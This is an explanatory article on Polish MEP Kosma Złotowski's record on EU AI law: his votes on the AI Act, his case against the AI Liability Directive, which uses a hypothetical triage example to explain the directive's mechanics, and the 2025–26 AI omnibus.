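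## His verdict on the final Act and his opposition to a further liability law

According to the European Parliament's record, Złotowski said in the debate of 12 March 2024 that the long negotiations on the AI Act had secured his group's priorities in the final text. He named the exemption for research and development, fewer requirements and burdens for small and medium-sized firms, a stronger role for regulatory sandboxes, and "real guarantees" for civil rights and privacy.

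The research exemption is the easiest of these to confirm, because it is in the Act. "Fewer requirements" overstates what SMEs get, which is mostly help with complying rather than exemptions. Other speakers disputed the guarantees for civil rights. Svenja Hahn said she would have liked stronger protection. Clara Ponsatí Obiols, a Catalan member who belonged to no political group, said the exceptions for biometric surveillance opened the door to authoritarianism.

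Złotowski then said that the rules would work only if the member states and the bodies applying them were competent and committed. This matters a great deal to small firms. Two companies with the same recruitment tool face the same law, but one may learn within weeks whether its tool is high-risk while the other waits a year.

Złotowski ended by saying that Europe had to educate, invest and innovate as well as regulate, and he hoped the AI Act would not get in the way of this. Few in the debate would have disagreed. Thierry Breton also called regulation only part of the EU's work on AI, and Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish member of the EPP, said that regulating was not enough.

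### How he voted

Parliament approved the Act the next day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2024) lists Złotowski among those in favour. He had voted for Parliament's negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 14 czerwca 2023 r* (2024), the Polish-language minutes. A month earlier he had backed the committees' version, as the European Parliament's *Roll call vote results* (2023) shows.

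Most of the ECR voted as he did, but the group was far from united. In June 2023, 37 of its members voted for the text, 8 against, and 16 abstained. In March 2024 the figures were 38, 8 and 13. The ECR members who had worked most closely with him on the bill also split:

| Member | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosma Złotowski | For | For |
| Adam Bielan | For | For |
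| Patryk Jaki | For | Abstained |
| Vincenzo Sofo | Abstained | For |
| Eugen Jurzyca | Against | Against |
| Rob Rooken | For | Against |

Rooken had rejected any exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification. The final Act contains several, which may be why he changed sides, although roll calls do not record reasons.

Just before the final vote in June 2023, Złotowski abstained on an amendment to add a recital directly after the one on live biometric identification. Parliament rejected the amendment, which was probably part of the EPP's attempt to allow exceptions to the ban. This is a guess, because the roll call gives only the amendment's number. If the guess is right, Złotowski did not support the EPP on that vote, even though his own amendments had contained similar exceptions.

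### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

A company that breaks the AI Act may be fined, but the fine does not go to the people the company harmed, who normally have to sue for compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove.

In most EU countries, someone who claims compensation outside a contract must prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault, and that the fault caused the damage. AI makes fault and causation especially hard to prove. The company holds the logs and technical documents, and even an expert who sees them may be unable to explain why the system produced a particular result.

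The proposal would still have required claimants to show fault, but it would have given them two new kinds of help. The first was disclosure of evidence, which applied only to high-risk systems. A claimant would ask the company for the relevant documents. If it refused, the claimant could go to court with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court could order the company to hand over the necessary evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

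The other was a presumption of causality, for which the claimant had to meet three conditions:

- The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, or the court presumed that it had.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did.
- What the system did had led to the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's output, and the defendant could try to disprove the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court thought the claimant would find the link excessively difficult to prove.

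Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and no nurse checks the result. The system places a nine-year-old girl with meningitis near the end of the queue, and she loses her hearing because of the delay. Her parents suspect the system but do not know how it works, and the hospital refuses to show them anything.

The parents use the girl's medical records to persuade a court to order disclosure. The documents show that the developer had tested the system only on adults and that its instructions ruled out using it for children. The hospital ignored those instructions, so it was at fault. Using an adult system on a child could easily produce a wrong ranking, so the court presumes that it did. The parents still need medical experts to show that earlier treatment would have saved her hearing. Even then, the hospital can win by showing, for instance, that the system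 would have ranked an adult with the same symptoms just as low.

If a doctor had made the decision after reading the system's advice, the directive would not have applied. The Commission thought ordinary liability rules could deal with human decisions.

The EU had meanwhile revised its 1985 Product Liability Directive. The new version, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. It has its own rules on disclosure and its own presumptions, but it gives people a different kind of claim:

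| | AI Liability Directive, as proposed | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can the claimant sue? | Anyone at fault, including the organisation using the system | Mainly the manufacturer or importer |
| What must the claimant show? | Fault, with the help described above | A defect in the product, but no fault |
| Who can claim? | People and companies | People only |
| For what harm? | Any harm that national law compensates, which can include discrimination | Death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data |

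The girl's parents could sue the software's manufacturer under the revised directive, but they might well lose because the software worked for adults and came with a clear warning. The directive gives them no claim against the hospital for misusing the software.

### Złotowski's case against it

The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) led on the proposal. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, who had also written the 2020 liability report, on which Złotowski was a shadow rapporteur. Złotowski was now the rapporteur for IMCO's opinion. In his draft of 29 January 2025 (IMCO-PA-768056), he called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked JURI to recommend rejecting it.

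According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, Złotowski argued that the EU had already passed enough legislation, including the AI Act, and should wait to see how the recent laws worked. He also argued that there was no good evidence that the EU needed another law, and that one could harm innovation and competitiveness. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that he had made much the same case in IMCO on 28 January, when he said that new legislation would be "detrimental to business" and that the EU should first look at the full impact of the Product Liability Directive.

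His best argument is about timing. When he wrote the draft, national governments still had almost two years to put the revised Product Liability Directive into their own law, and it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court could have applied it. But this also makes it harder to call the AI Liability Directive unnecessary, because nobody could know yet whether the revised rules were sufficient. Waiting for proof could also take many years. If a product goes on sale in 2027 and injures someone in 2028, the first judgment might come in 2030.

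Hahn agreed with him that evidence was lacking, saying that, according to many stakeholders, there was "no known case" outside the current legal regime. That may be true, since national law already lets people sue whoever carelessly harmed them. The directive was for people who had the right to sue but could not prove their case. Many of them would never go to court, so they are unlikely to appear in a list of known cases.

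The harm to business is harder to judge. The directive would not have regulated how companies built or documented their systems, and a provider that followed the AI Act would already have had most of the documents a court might request. Companies would have paid for lawyers, insurance and more successful claims. A small firm might also have settled a weak claim because it could not afford to disprove a presumption.

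Złotowski had himself called for a revision of liability rules in 2020. The EU had revised its product liability law by 2025, so he could reasonably say it had done what he asked. But he had also wanted to protect businesses and public administrations that bought AI products, and the revised directive gives them no claim. The AI Liability Directive would have helped companies as well as individuals.

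### The defenders' reply

Voss defended the proposal as good for business. He told IMCO that the member states had 27 different liability laws and that a common approach would not create an administrative problem for companies. He was prepared to drop the proposal if it added no value. Euronews reported his argument that differences between countries were worst for SMEs and start-ups, which lacked legal expertise, and widened the gap between them and large technology companies from outside the EU.

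Voss and Złotowski therefore both claimed to be protecting small firms. A firm that sells in ten countries would gain from common rules, while one that sells only at home would mostly face a greater risk of losing in court. Voss probably overstated the gain, because the directive would have harmonised only some rules on evidence. Each country would still have decided what counted as fault and how much compensation to award, and could have kept rules more favourable to claimants.

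The Social Democrats and The Left supported the directive because it extended consumers' rights. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other organisations, backed it as a way to improve victims' rights, according to the EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive*. But it worried that judges would interpret the rules differently and asked for clear definitions.

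BEUC, the European umbrella organisation for consumer groups, objected in 2022 that under the Commission's proposal consumers would still have to prove fault, which it thought practically impossible with an opaque AI system. A study for Parliament favoured making the providers and users of high-risk systems pay for harm even if they had been careful, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. On this view, special disclosure rules would be unnecessary because liability would no longer depend on fault. Parliament had asked for a similar regime in 2020.

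### The end of the proposal

In February 2025, about two weeks after Złotowski's draft, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. In Parliament, the centre-left, The Left and the Greens wanted to continue with the directive, while the EPP and the ECR broadly supported scrapping it, according to Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*.

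IMCO kept working on its opinion anyway, with Złotowski in charge, although he wanted to close the file. On 20 May the committee backed his position by 32 votes to 15, adopting an opinion that rejected the directive outright, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reported. The opinion was only advice to JURI and came three months after the Commission announced the withdrawal, so it cannot have prompted that decision. His draft came before the announcement, but nothing shows that it influenced the Commission.

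JURI had planned to vote in January 2026, with a plenary vote to follow in February, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal before then. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reported that JURI decided on 3 December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court. The family in the example would now have to rely on national law against the hospital, and its chances would depend on how much the courts in its country help claimants prove their case.

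### The AI omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus to simplify parts of the AI Act. It was part of a wider package meant to help businesses innovate and cut administrative costs (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The IMCO and LIBE committees approved their version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*).

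Piotr Müller was now the ECR's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, but Złotowski still took some part. In *Amendement 122* (2026), Müller, Italian ECR member Stefano Cavedagna and Złotowski proposed a change to the committees' text on behalf of the group. The EU's public catalogue lists the amendment's signatories and its file, but not what it would have changed or whether it passed.

A better-documented ECR proposal from the same period would have exempted internal AI systems used for essential business operations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. Depending on the definition, the exemption could have covered harmless delivery-planning software, but also software that assesses a company's own employees, which the Act treats as high-risk. ERTICO did not name Złotowski or link the proposal to Amendment 122.

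On 26 March Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It wanted to require companies that provide AI systems to help improve their staff's understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, apparently published that day, the ECR Group said it had supported the compromise with reservations, but that key proposals to reduce burdens had failed. Müller called the result "not the worst possible outcome" but far from what Europe needed.

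Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. Müller now sharpened his criticism in an ECR Group statement. He asked whether Europe wanted to develop AI or only regulations for it, and complained that the Commission was taking powers away from the member states. Złotowski had also resisted EU-level enforcement in 2020, but the statement does not mention him.

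The biggest change for companies was extra time to comply. The duties for listed high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*, Parliament's March position moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. The final law has the same dates.

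The omnibus also extended some of the help for SMEs, including lower maximum fines, to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million, the maximum fine for most infringements falls from €15 million to €1.8 million, or 3% of turnover.

Governments also now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes, a year longer than before, according to Your AI Reference, an unofficial site that cites the Council. A small firm in a country that is slow to set one up may therefore wait another year for one of the benefits Złotowski praised in March 2024. The firm will still be better placed than under the original timetable, because the sandbox deadline now falls four months before the duties for listed high-risk systems begin, instead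 of on the same day. Four months is still a short time to join a sandbox, test a product and fix whatever the authority finds.
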